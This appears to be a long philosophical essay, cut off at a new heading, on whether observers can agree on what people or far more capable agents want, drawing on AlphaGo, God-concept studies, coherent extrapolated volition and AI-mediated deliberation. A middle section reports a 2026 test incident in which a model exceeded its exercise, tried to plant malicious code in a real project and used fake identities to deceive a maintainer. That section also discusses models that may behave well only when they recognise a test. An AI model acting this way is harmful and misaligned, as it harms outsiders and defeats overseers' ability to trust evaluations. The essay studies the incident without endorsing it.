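Suppose Kate would certainly accept a 10% risk of death for a hundred times her income and certainly refuse a 50% risk, but has no settled answer in between. Harry and Joan both correctly predict that she would accept a 5% risk and refuse a 60% risk. At 30%, Harry predicts that she would accept and Joan that she would refuse. Neither has misread her, because there is no fact about which she wants. If she happens to accept on the day, that doesn't show that Harry knew her better.

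This explanation may not fit every disagreement. Harry and Joan could test it by questioning Kate on several occasions, starting from a different risk each time. If her answers range from 10% to 50%, their disagreement is no wider than her own uncertainty. If she keeps returning to about 14%, what she wants is fairly settled, and Harry has misjudged it. An AI could run the same test and record a range where the answers vary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list such ranges as one way to represent incomplete preferences.

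The order of the questions would matter. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 44 students heard three different unpleasant sounds and considered a different amount of money for each. Some students considered 10 cents, then 50, then 90, while others considered the same amounts in reverse. For the last sound, those who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who started at 90 asked for 63, so the first amount influenced them more than the latest one. An AI that began by asking Kate about a 40% risk might therefore get a higher figure than one that began with 1%. Her later answers could be consistent enough to hide the influence of the first question.

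## Can people agree about what a far more capable agent wants?

Kate may have no settled answer about a 30% risk of death, but Harry and Joan at least know roughly how she thinks. They would know much less about an agent far more capable than any human. People might have to judge what such an agent wants before deciding whether to trust it. The agent might also have to judge what people want in order to help them. Harry and Joan may misjudge the agent because they can't follow its plans, while the agent may predict everything Kate does and still be wrong about what she wants.

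### When a good move looks like a mistake

Inverse planning works for a dot in a maze because observers can see which routes lead to which goal. To judge how likely an action is under each goal, the observer has to plan about as well as the target does.

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where strong human players would hardly ever put one at that stage. According to AlphaGo's model of human play, the probability that a human would choose that move was about one in 10,000. Professional commentators suspected it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and the move is now famous for its brilliance.

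Suppose an observer knows that figure and nothing else about AlphaGo. The board had about 325 empty points, so a player who placed stones at random would have chosen this one with a probability of 1/325. Comparing the two explanations gives

$$\frac{P(\text{move 37} \mid \text{plays at random})}{P(\text{move 37} \mid \text{wants to win, plans like a human})} \approx \frac{1/325}{1/10{,}000} \approx 31$$

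Under a human model of planning, AlphaGo's move, taken alone, was 31 times as likely if it was playing at random as if it wanted to win. Nobody concluded that it was playing at random, because it had already played 18 strong moves in the game and everyone knew that its programmers wanted it to win. But two observers who didn't know this could have used the same model, agreed with each other and both been wrong.

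An observer who knows that the agent plans better than people do should stop treating strange moves as mistakes, but she still can't tell which goal a strange move serves. If the move seems equally likely whatever the agent wants, the ratio is 1, and seeing it shouldn't change her mind. Harry and Joan would each keep the guess they started with, and watching more such moves wouldn't bring them closer to agreement.

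### Judging by results

Harry doesn't need to understand move 37 to tell that AlphaGo was trying to win. AlphaGo won the match by four games to one, and Lee Sedol is too strong a player to beat four times by accident. Even a beginner could infer AlphaGo's goal from that result once the match was over.

A very capable agent's goal should be easier to infer from its results than a person's. Someone who loses at go may still have wanted to win, so the loss is weak evidence of their goal. A more capable agent achieves its goal more often, so its results are better evidence of what the goal was. Observers who couldn't agree about any single action might therefore agree about the agent's goal after seeing enough outcomes.

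However, an outcome can fit several goals. AlphaGo's programmers trained it to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so when it was ahead it would give up points to make the win safer. Someone who thought it was trying to win by as much as possible would have taken these moves for mistakes, even though its record of wins fits both goals. Observers also started with a very short list of possible goals because the rules of Go define winning, and nobody has such a list for an agent acting in the world at large.

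Early results may be especially uninformative about what an agent wants. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so Harry and Joan could watch an agent acquire them for years and agree only that it wanted more of them. By the time they saw what the agent wanted them for, it might be too late for anyone to object. Observers could still learn from smaller projects the agent had finished, if it wanted the same things when more was at stake.

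### Attributing wants to God

If observers can't tell what an agent wants from its actions or their results, they have to rely on what they already assume about it. Psychologists have studied such assumptions about God, whom many people believe to be far more capable than any human.

Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, played short recorded stories to university students and then asked what was in them. In one, a boy swimming in a river gets his leg caught between two rocks and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world when the boy starts praying, and soon pushes one of the rocks away. The students had about two seconds to judge whether the story included certain statements, such as that God had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy. The story did not include that statement, and someone who thinks God can do many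 things at once has no reason to remember that it did.

Westh (2011) reports in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts* that the students were right about 86% of the ordinary details but only 39% of the statements about God. Yet on a questionnaire, nearly all of them had described a God without such human limits. They distorted the stories without noticing, though they seemed to do better if they had filled in the questionnaire first. Harry and Joan might likewise both say that a superior AI doesn't think like a person, then interpret it as if it did.

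The experiment is only indirect evidence about wants, because none of the errors concerned what God wanted. As Westh points out, some of them concerned whether God moves or occupies a particular place, which has more to do with bodies than with minds. The wording may also have encouraged people to picture God as humanlike, since "before long" suggests that the boy had to wait his turn.

Epley, Converse and colleagues (2009) addressed the question more directly in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*. They asked Americans for their own views on issues such as abortion and the death penalty, and what they thought God, the average American and public figures such as Bill Gates believed. In surveys of Boston commuters, students and a national sample, people's own views matched the ones they attributed to God more closely than the ones they attributed to other people.

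The match alone doesn't show which view came first, because believers may take their opinions from what they think God wants. *Creating God in one's own image* (Yong, 2009) describes two experiments in which researchers addressed this by changing people's opinions. In one, 145 volunteers read either a strong argument for affirmative action and a weak one against it, or the reverse. In the other, 59 different people wrote and performed a speech about the death penalty, some of them arguing against their own position. In both experiments, people's estimates of God's view moved with their own views, but their estimates of other people's views did not do so consistently.

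A simple model shows what this implies for agreement. Suppose an observer's estimate $e$ of a target's view is a mixture of her own view $s$ and what she knows about the target, $k$:

$$e = w\,s + (1-w)\,k$$

If Harry and Joan know the same things about the target, $k$ cancels out when we compare them:

$$e_H - e_J = w\,(s_H - s_J)$$

Suppose Harry supports a policy at 8 out of 10 and Joan at 2, and each estimates how much someone else supports it. For a politician with a long public record, they might give their own views a weight $w$ of 0.2, and their estimates would differ by 1.2 points. For an agent they hardly understand, $w$ might be 0.8, and their estimates would differ by 4.8 points. But if Joan also supported the policy at 8, their estimates would match in both cases, whatever the politician or the agent really thought. So like-minded people could agree closely about a superior agent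 without knowing anything about it.

A more charitable reading explains the experiments' results about as well as projection does. Someone who believes that God is always right about morality, and who becomes convinced that the death penalty is wrong, should conclude that God opposes it. She isn't projecting, because she wouldn't draw the same conclusion about Bill Gates. An observer who trusted a superior AI's moral judgment could reason the same way, and her estimate of what the AI wants would still depend on her own opinions.

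Believers don't simply assume God shares their views, though. The John Templeton Foundation's *Exploring how children and adults think about the minds of God* describes research in which adults said God was less likely than they were to accept morally controversial practices. Religious teaching presumably gives people some idea of God that doesn't depend on their own opinions.

People don't all have the same idea of God. *Dimensional Structure of and Variation in Anthropomorphic Concepts of God* found that Catholics and people with no religion thought of God as more human-like than Protestants and Muslims did. But religious affiliation accounted for only about 9% of the variation between participants, so people with the same affiliation also differed a good deal, though some of this may be measurement noise.

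As Epley told Yong, "Religious agents don't lend themselves to public polling", so nobody can check which of these people is right. But investigators can question an AI, put it back in the same situation with one detail changed, and read much of its reasoning.

### What did Mythos 5 want?

Two organisations did this in 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, had given the model a cybersecurity exercise: retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented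 identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 is not far more capable than every human. The investigators could follow its plans and read its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. If observers struggle to say what this model wanted, they will probably struggle more with a far more capable one.

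AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, attributed the conduct mainly to persistence. The model was trying to complete its task, and deceiving people was one way it found to do so. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led it to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But it also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI could not yet say when the model understood that it was acting in the real world.

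That left two main readings of Mythos 5's conduct. It may have wanted to avoid harming people but mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise. Or it may have wanted to finish the task and cared little about who it was dealing with. As with Kate's lunch, an observer can keep either view of what it wanted by changing which mistakes they attribute to it.

AISI (2026) and Anthropic both published further analyses on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AISI's researchers tested the first reading. They put the model back at the point just before the attack, this time with a simulated internet. They also edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four,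 Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and break the rules. But with all 16, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25.

If a simple mistake had caused the attack, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", accepting the conclusion that let it finish the task whether or not the evidence supported it. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. It also sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial.

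The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer of these errors than Mythos 5, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The evidence against the innocent reading is strong, but the researchers accept that the evidence for a particular motive is weaker. They thought the model was probably driven to complete its tasks, but said this was hard to analyse and that they lacked information about its training. The explicit instruction stopped most of the attacks. A model that cared only about finishing should have ignored it, so Mythos 5 apparently gave some weight to what it was told, and much less to evidence that it would hurt someone.

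Anthropic examined the most serious run in depth and then the other eight. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That phrase is compatible with AISI's account, but it describes how the model treated the maintainer, while "motivated reasoning" describes how the model came to treat the attack as acceptable. Neither phrase fully describes what the model wanted. AISI's experiments make it hard to believe that the model sincerely took the maintainer for part of a game. If it had, it might have been like a poker player who bluffs without wanting to deceive people in general.

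The two teams shared and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. AISI's counts of how models behaved and reasoned also relied on a single judge, Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The counts alone can't show how often several people reading the same transcript would agree on what the model wanted.

### Good behaviour is harder to read

AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that resembled the incident. They recorded how often each model attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it stopped before that step.

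| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |

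An observer who judged only by results would draw the same conclusion about the last two models, since neither attempted the final step. But GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be too difficult, so it might attempt one if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or against the rules. (GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret for another reason. In 89% of its runs, it said that the results it was getting were fabricated, which they were.)

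Even a good reason may be misleading if the model suspects a test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Their restraint is consistent both with wanting to avoid harm and with wanting to do well in front of examiners. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the better behaviour to the training.

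So the experts largely agreed about the model that behaved badly and disagreed about the ones that behaved well. This gives people less reason to hope that they can infer a superior agent's goals from its results. AlphaGo had no reason to hide that it wanted to win, but an agent that knows people are judging it by its results can produce the results they hope to see for as long as that serves its other goals.

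### An alien who studies people

When the superior agent is the observer, it can follow Kate's plans easily and may know what she will do before she does. Armstrong had suggested that an alien species' theory of mind might be impossible to learn. When the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked whether this would be true for a very intelligent observer, Armstrong invented an alien to show how such an observer could still go wrong.

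The alien notices that people say different things in public and in private, and when they are emotional and when they are calm. Members of her own species reveal what they really want in public, under strong emotion, so she assumes that humans do too. She finds plenty of support for this. People mock their boss in private, but they praise him in public and do what he says, so their actions match the praise. When some people write calmly about how authentic strong emotions are, she thinks they are accidentally admitting the truth.

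If Kate tried to correct the alien, she would naturally take her aside and calmly explain that people are usually more sincere in private. The alien has already decided that calm, private remarks are mostly a matter of convention, so she would politely agree and change nothing. Kate might take a long time to discover this, because the alien saves her sincere opinions for emotional public speeches.

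Kate could make an emotional public speech of her own. But other people's speeches would contradict it, and hers would sound odd because she had calmly decided in private to give it. The alien might conclude that public speeches don't count when they express private, calm opinions. It would be right about Kate's speech, which was a performance. Armstrong argues that learning something true about people has made the alien's overall picture of them worse.

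The ratio that made move 37 misleading also explains why these corrections fail:

$$\frac{P(\text{correction} \mid \text{calm speech is sincere})}{P(\text{correction} \mid \text{calm speech is mere convention})}$$

If calm speech is sincere, Kate will probably object to the alien's theory that it is mere convention. But the alien also expects polite people to object if her theory is true. Both probabilities are high, so their ratio is close to 1 and the objection gives the alien almost no evidence about which theory is right. If she thinks objections are even more likely under her own theory, each one slightly confirms it.

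Her theory can be wrong and still work well. *Theories of God* gives a similar example from physics. Many people think of force as something inside a moving object that keeps it going. This idea is mistaken, but it is internally consistent, and people can draw many conclusions from it.

### Could the alien find out?

Shah's challenge has more force against some versions of Armstrong's claim than others. In the strong version, even a perfectly rational observer with unlimited time could never learn what people want. This follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem if she may use only observations and no assumptions about how wants relate to behaviour. In the weaker version, a clever observer with plenty of data couldn't learn it in a reasonable time. The alien's story is about the weaker version, and whether that version is true depends on how many assumptions she needs. Armstrong thought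 a few correct assumptions and a lot of observation might be enough, but he feared that she would need more than people expect.

One commenter was surprised that the alien was confident enough to act. Armstrong replied that the alien may predict human behaviour far better than humans do, so she has every reason to think that she understands them. She would hesitate only if she realised that good predictions don't establish what people want. The commenter's objection is still serious, because an observer clever enough to predict everything Kate does could presumably also work out that other theories predict it equally well.

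Another commenter proposed ignoring what people say and watching how they obtain energy, which every species needs. Armstrong answered that the alien would then see people pass up many chances to make money and might conclude that they don't want to be rich. The commenter replied that people may not have noticed those chances, just as ants can like sugar but not go to a spill they haven't found. That is sensible, but the alien then needs one assumption to distinguish not noticing from not caring, and another to distinguish both from being unable to carry out a plan.

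One suggestion was for the alien to find facts that people have a motive to lie about, such as how much they earn, and check whether their public or private statements are more often true. This would work for facts, but to apply the result to wants, she would have to assume that people who are honest about their income in private are also honest in private about what they want. Human psychologists make assumptions like this all the time, and they start with a human theory of mind.

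The most awkward objection came from a reader who thought the alien was partly right. People sometimes say things in anger that they don't mean, but some use strong emotion to say what they would otherwise hold back. If Harry thinks Kate meant what she shouted at the party and Joan thinks she meant what she said the next morning, the alien can't settle the matter by copying human judgment, because she first has to choose whose judgment to copy.

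### An observer trained on human writing

Today's language models, by contrast, have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, including novels, court reports and advice columns in which people constantly say what other people want. One commenter argued that an AI needs labelled examples of what is good or bad, and that these would tell it whether to trust calm or emotional speech. Human writing contains many such labels. A model can therefore often predict what Harry and Joan would say about Kate without having to rediscover the human theory of mind from outside.

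But the alien can predict their answer without using it. It could write an excellent guide to human opinions about sincerity and still regard them as a local custom. Existing models show a similar gap. In AISI's replication of the incident, six of the seven models whose results Järviniemi and colleagues compared frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. They suggested that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

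Someone who checks a model's understanding by asking it questions is therefore in much the same position as Kate, whose alien politely agreed with her. Nobody has shown that the models were hiding anything, but a correct answer shows only that a model can produce the human judgment. Observers have to watch the model during a task to find out whether that judgment guides its actions.

Predicting what people think someone wants also helps less where people disagree. If someone asks whether Kate would want her brain uploaded, a model might correctly predict that 60% of people would say yes. But that figure describes observers' opinions, not what Kate herself wants, so the model still has to decide whether to follow the majority, Kate's own view of personal identity, or something else.

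A superior observer might also have good reasons to depart from human judgment. Healthy people underestimated how happy dialysis patients were, and an AI that knew this shouldn't copy their mistake. It could ask patients, compare thousands of cases and conclude that Kate would want a treatment her whole family expected her to refuse. Its choice would look to Harry and Joan much as move 37 looked to the commentators, whether the AI was right, had misread Kate, or had understood her but wanted something else. They could wait for Kate's verdict, as the commentators could wait for the end of the game, but if the treatment had changed what she cared about, they might not agree on whether her verdict counted.

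## Does reflection or discussion bring people's judgments together?

Harry and Joan have had only a few minutes to consider whether Kate would want her brain uploaded, and Kate may never have considered it. Perhaps they would agree if all three knew more and had time to think. An AI could then aim at Kate's idealised wants instead of anyone's first reaction.

### What people would want if they knew more

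Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition". Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

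Under Yudkowsky's full proposal, an AI would estimate what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act only on wants that many people strongly shared and few strongly opposed. Yudkowsky intended this as a first step, since the wants it estimated might include replacing the whole procedure with something better.

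He defined several terms for wants that are hard to extrapolate. Spread is unpredictability, as when an AI can predict only that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated wants to you as you are now. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes immediately, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, people would find their own extrapolated wants incomprehensible.

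Kate's volition about uploading would have a lot of spread if she would accept uploading in about half the ways her thinking might develop. She would be muddled about the pleasure implant if she would regret having it and also resent being without it.

### Where wants do not cohere

In Yudkowsky's account of coherence, a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. He gave no formula, but if strengths of preference added up, the minority would have to care more than six times as much. So the AI would have to compare how strongly different people want things, which observers judge much less reliably than what people want.

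Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. This fits the earlier example in which Harry and Joan ranked two good futures differently but agreed about social collapse. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, likewise suggests that nearly everyone might want to avoid becoming paperclips.

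Where people's wants depend on decisions they haven't yet made, the AI should leave their options open and wait. If there is too much spread and muddle to extrapolate at all, it should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt would "fail visibly and safely". Yudkowsky was still revising the details as he published, and came to think that the rules about how much agreement to require might belong to a later stage.

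He therefore never needed everyone to agree about everything. But if people's extrapolated wants cohered only on avoiding disasters, the AI could do little to help Kate choose between two good lives.

We might also learn little about Kate from agreement across humanity. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that was 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would accept some proposition, even though it couldn't predict individuals nearly as well. Kate could still be among the roughly one fifth who wouldn't accept it. The overall percentage can be easier to predict than any one person's answer, just as a panel's average can be stable when its members disagree.

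### Many ways to idealise one person

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that even one person has a single set of idealised wants. He argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that people's wants, habits and beliefs are tangled together, so we can't make someone cleverer and better informed while keeping her wants fixed, as we could if her brain stored them in a separate list. Idealisation is supposed to turn that tangle into a consistent set of wants, so we can't use that set to check whether the idealisation worked.

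Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Kate, an altruist, learns that it would convert her too. Harry thinks an idealised Kate should have read it, because she should know everything. Joan thinks the novel is a kind of brainwashing. If Kate read it, she would side with Harry. Harry and Joan can predict exactly what Kate would think with and without the novel, but they still disagree about what she ideally wants.

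Having Kate read every book ever written might not help, because the order could matter. She might dismiss whichever she read second, the novel or the Stoics.

Carlsmith also imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain it further to anyone with a human brain. Ordinary Joe must choose between creating this world and creating one full of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have become an alien who started out as Joe.

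Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the right procedure. Giving people all the facts is the most natural, but facts alone don't settle conflicts between wants. Someone unsure how much she cares about the suffering of fish could learn everything about fish and still be unsure. Kate's own views about how to reflect might decide the matter instead, but she may be torn about that too, and if her views did decide it, she could never be wrong about how to reflect. We also can't settle it by asking how an idealised Kate would want us to idealise her, because a brainwashed Kate might approve of the brainwashing.

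He accepts that the many possible versions of a person could still agree about some things. For example, few of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible. This leaves room for Yudkowsky's proposal, which also allowed that different starting procedures could lead to different results. Yudkowsky found this acceptable as long as each result was a nice place to live.

But somebody has to judge whether it is nice. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who could only approve or reject the outcome. He worried that the judge might reject a good future because it was strange, as an American from 1800 might have been horrified by the America of 2000. Carlsmith's ordinary Joe has the same difficulty with the mirrors.

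### Extending a concept is philosophical work

In a 2026 essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith considers how an AI should apply human concepts to situations people have never encountered. Philosophers do something similar when they test a proposed definition of knowledge on strange cases and, if it conflicts with their intuitions, revise one or the other until the two fit. They can disagree about which to revise, and he thinks there may be no objectively correct answer, especially in ethics. People may still want the concept extended in their own way, even if they can't say what that way is.

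For example, Harry and Joan, who disagree about uploading, have to decide whether "surviving" extends to being copied. More thought would make each of them more consistent, but possibly in different ways. Carlsmith likewise says that people in general may refine the same values differently.

He expects a very capable AI to understand how people would extend a concept. His main worry is whether it would use that understanding, which was also the problem with Armstrong's alien. His most important example is manipulation. An AI that wants to avoid manipulating Kate can't always ask her what counts as manipulation, because it may know that she will answer yes if it puts the question one way and no if it puts it another way. The same problem would arise if an AI helped Harry and Joan reflect. They might end up agreeing because the AI had led them both to the same conclusion.

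Carlsmith doesn't think every such mistake would be disastrous, because the features that make a case hard to classify often also make it matter less. For example, someone who values life may not care much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive. The stakes remain high with uploading, though, because whether the copy is Kate determines whether she lives or dies. Carlsmith also points out that people can see where a consensus has formed in ethics but can't run an experiment to check whether it is right.

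### Would reflective people converge?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill doubt that most people would come to agree on what makes the future good and want to bring it about. They compare reflection to walking from a shared starting point. People who have walked ten metres are still close together whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart.

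A simple model shows what this comparison depends on. If two people each take $n$ steps of length 1 in random directions, the typical distance between them is

$$d = \sqrt{2n}$$

which is about 4.5 after ten steps and 1,400 after a million. But suppose that before each step, both move a tenth of the way back towards the starting point. The distance then never typically exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1 - 0.9^2}} \approx 3.2$$

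however long they walk. Even a weak pull towards a common place would keep them together. If they felt pulls towards two different places, they would end up permanently apart.

Optimists have several reasons to expect reflection and discussion to bring people's judgments together. Human brains are very similar. Many disagreements are really about facts, and better information should reduce them. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, because they expect different consequences. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have also converged over the last few centuries, although people's circumstances have changed enormously.

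Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that better advice would remove many factual errors, but they don't find the historical argument convincing. Liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, or because they suited industrial economies. Some people also changed their views under pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. So people can begin by conforming and later sincerely agree, and an observer couldn't tell from the agreement alone how it came about.

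Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people could agree on a general theory and still want very different futures. Two people might both decide that only pleasure matters, but disagree about which of countless possible experiences is most pleasant. They call such unsettled details "free parameters", and see no reason why different people who reflect should settle them all the same way.

They ask whether people would agree closely enough to reach a nearly perfect future, which is a stricter standard than Harry and Joan need. Harry and Joan could fall short of it and still agree about almost every decision Kate will face. Many wants also concern only a person's own life. If Kate prefers chocolate ice cream and Harry prefers vanilla, they don't need to agree, even after reflection.

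Kate might not want anyone to act on her idealised wants anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone buying their partner a birthday present. After countless years of ethical reflection, the buyer might conclude that their partner's interests deserve no special weight and that the money should go elsewhere. Most people would presumably still buy the present.

### Compromise without convergence

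Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about compromise. MacAskill once estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value, but he now estimates 5% to 10%. People who want different things can each get most of what they want if they don't compete for the same resources. Suppose two equally powerful groups have 1,000 galaxies to divide. The table shows how much each group achieves, as a share of what it could achieve with all 1,000.

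| What the groups want | How they use the galaxies | First group gets | Second group gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first needs one galaxy, the second wants as many as possible | 1 and 999 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Both want as many as possible, for incompatible uses | 500 each | 50% | 50% |
| Both want as many as possible, but a shared use gives each 80% of what it wants | 1,000 shared | 80% | 80% |

If one group cared most about happiness and another about wisdom, they could compromise on a society whose members were both very happy and very wise. Similar groups may find it harder to compromise. For example, two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that cares about the environment.

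People who want different things can still compromise, but they have to know what they want. If Kate doesn't know whether she would survive uploading, she can't say what she would give up to have it or avoid it, and anyone bargaining for her would have to guess.

Knowing what other people want also makes it easier to threaten them. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a few threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the value that compromise creates.

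### Fifteen minutes with the Habermas Machine

Researchers can test whether structured discussion brings people's opinions closer, though they can't give Harry and Joan a million years to reflect. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested this using an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, in research involving 5,734 participants.

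Members of a small group each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted group statements, and a second used each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning draft. Participants criticised that draft, the system produced revised versions, and the group voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

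The model that predicts people's rankings attributes desires to them in a simple way. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people strongly endorsed. So a system can learn to predict what people will accept on familiar political questions, at least after reading what they think.

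Groups were less divided after AI-mediated discussion, an effect Tessler and colleagues did not find when people simply shared their opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This modest majority is weaker evidence, because preferring one mediator's writing doesn't show how far anyone changed their mind.

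### Is it group pressure?

The students' bids to hear an unpleasant sound also moved closer together, but towards a price that depended on an arbitrary question. People in a discussion could similarly drift towards whatever their group seemed to think.

Some features of the experiment count against this. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that participants could not interact directly, so nobody had to disagree with someone face to face. People who only read other members' opinions also learned where the group stood, but they didn't become less divided. After the round of criticism, the AI's statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight, so the majority did not simply get its way.

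Comparing separate groups is another way to tell persuasion from group pressure. Suppose one group's average support for lowering the voting age is 4 out of 10 and another's is 6. If pressure only draws people towards their own group's average, the averages will stay at 4 and 6, with less disagreement inside each group. If both groups hear a persuasive argument, both averages might move to 7. Tessler, Evans and colleagues repeated their experiment with a representative sample of the British public and report that different groups shifted in convergent ways on some topics.

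Pressure towards each group's average doesn't easily explain that result. But pressure from majorities could, if most groups began with a majority on the same side. A slant in the AI mediator could too, because every group had the same one. People may also feel some pressure from the group statement, since it describes what they supposedly have in common. Face-to-face conformity is unlikely to explain the effect, but the evidence doesn't show how much came from good arguments.

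### Agreeing on a statement

People who sincerely agree on a statement may still disagree about what people want. Citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and make recommendations, have considered genome editing in Britain and elsewhere. Suppose Harry and Joan sit on one, and both vote to let parents edit an embryo to prevent a fatal childhood disease. Harry is sure the child would want this. Joan thinks nobody can know that, but she believes parents should be free to decide.

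They could also agree completely about what the child would want but vote differently, because Joan fears the technology will spread to less serious conditions. An AI therefore can't infer from a jury's vote how closely the jurors agree about what anyone wants.

The outcome also depends on the rule for choosing a statement. Suppose four people would rate one statement 9 out of 10 and a fifth would rate it 1, while all five would rate a blander statement 6. A rule based on total ratings would select the first statement, by 37 points to 30, but one that protects the least satisfied person would select the second. The researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, partly because people could gain influence by exaggerating their ratings. An AI that tried to act on coherent extrapolated volition would have to make a similar choice of rule,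 even if it knew exactly what everyone would want after reflection.

Some critics think aiming for consensus is a mistake. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas himself did not believe discussion should be organised to produce it. An older system, Pol.is, instead groups people by how they vote on one another's statements and shows where they disagree. If an AI is supposed to leave options open where people want different things, information about where they disagree could be more useful than a statement they all endorse.

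The later *Habermolt* (2026) proposes an even larger role for AI, with AI representatives deliberating for people, who otherwise have to keep reading and writing as a discussion develops. Kate's representative might hear an argument about uploading that she has never heard and have to predict whether it would change her mind. The representatives could reach agreement quickly, but that agreement would be worth little to Kate if her representative had guessed wrong.

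Researchers would need a different experiment to test whether discussion helps observers judge what someone else wants. Several groups could privately predict Kate's answers, discuss her, and predict again, and the researchers could compare both sets of predictions with what she says. In the experiment on couples, asking the partner directly was what helped. Harry and Joan could come to agree about Kate by discussing her without either of them learning anything new about her.

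## How much agreement does worst-case value learning need?

Harry and Joan may never agree about some far cases, however long they talk. For many uses of AI, this would hardly matter. A music service that misjudges one song in ten is still useful, because a bad song does little harm. But if an AI compares a huge number of possible futures and brings about the one it rates highest, it will tend to choose futures it has misjudged.

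### Choosing the best of a thousand mistakes

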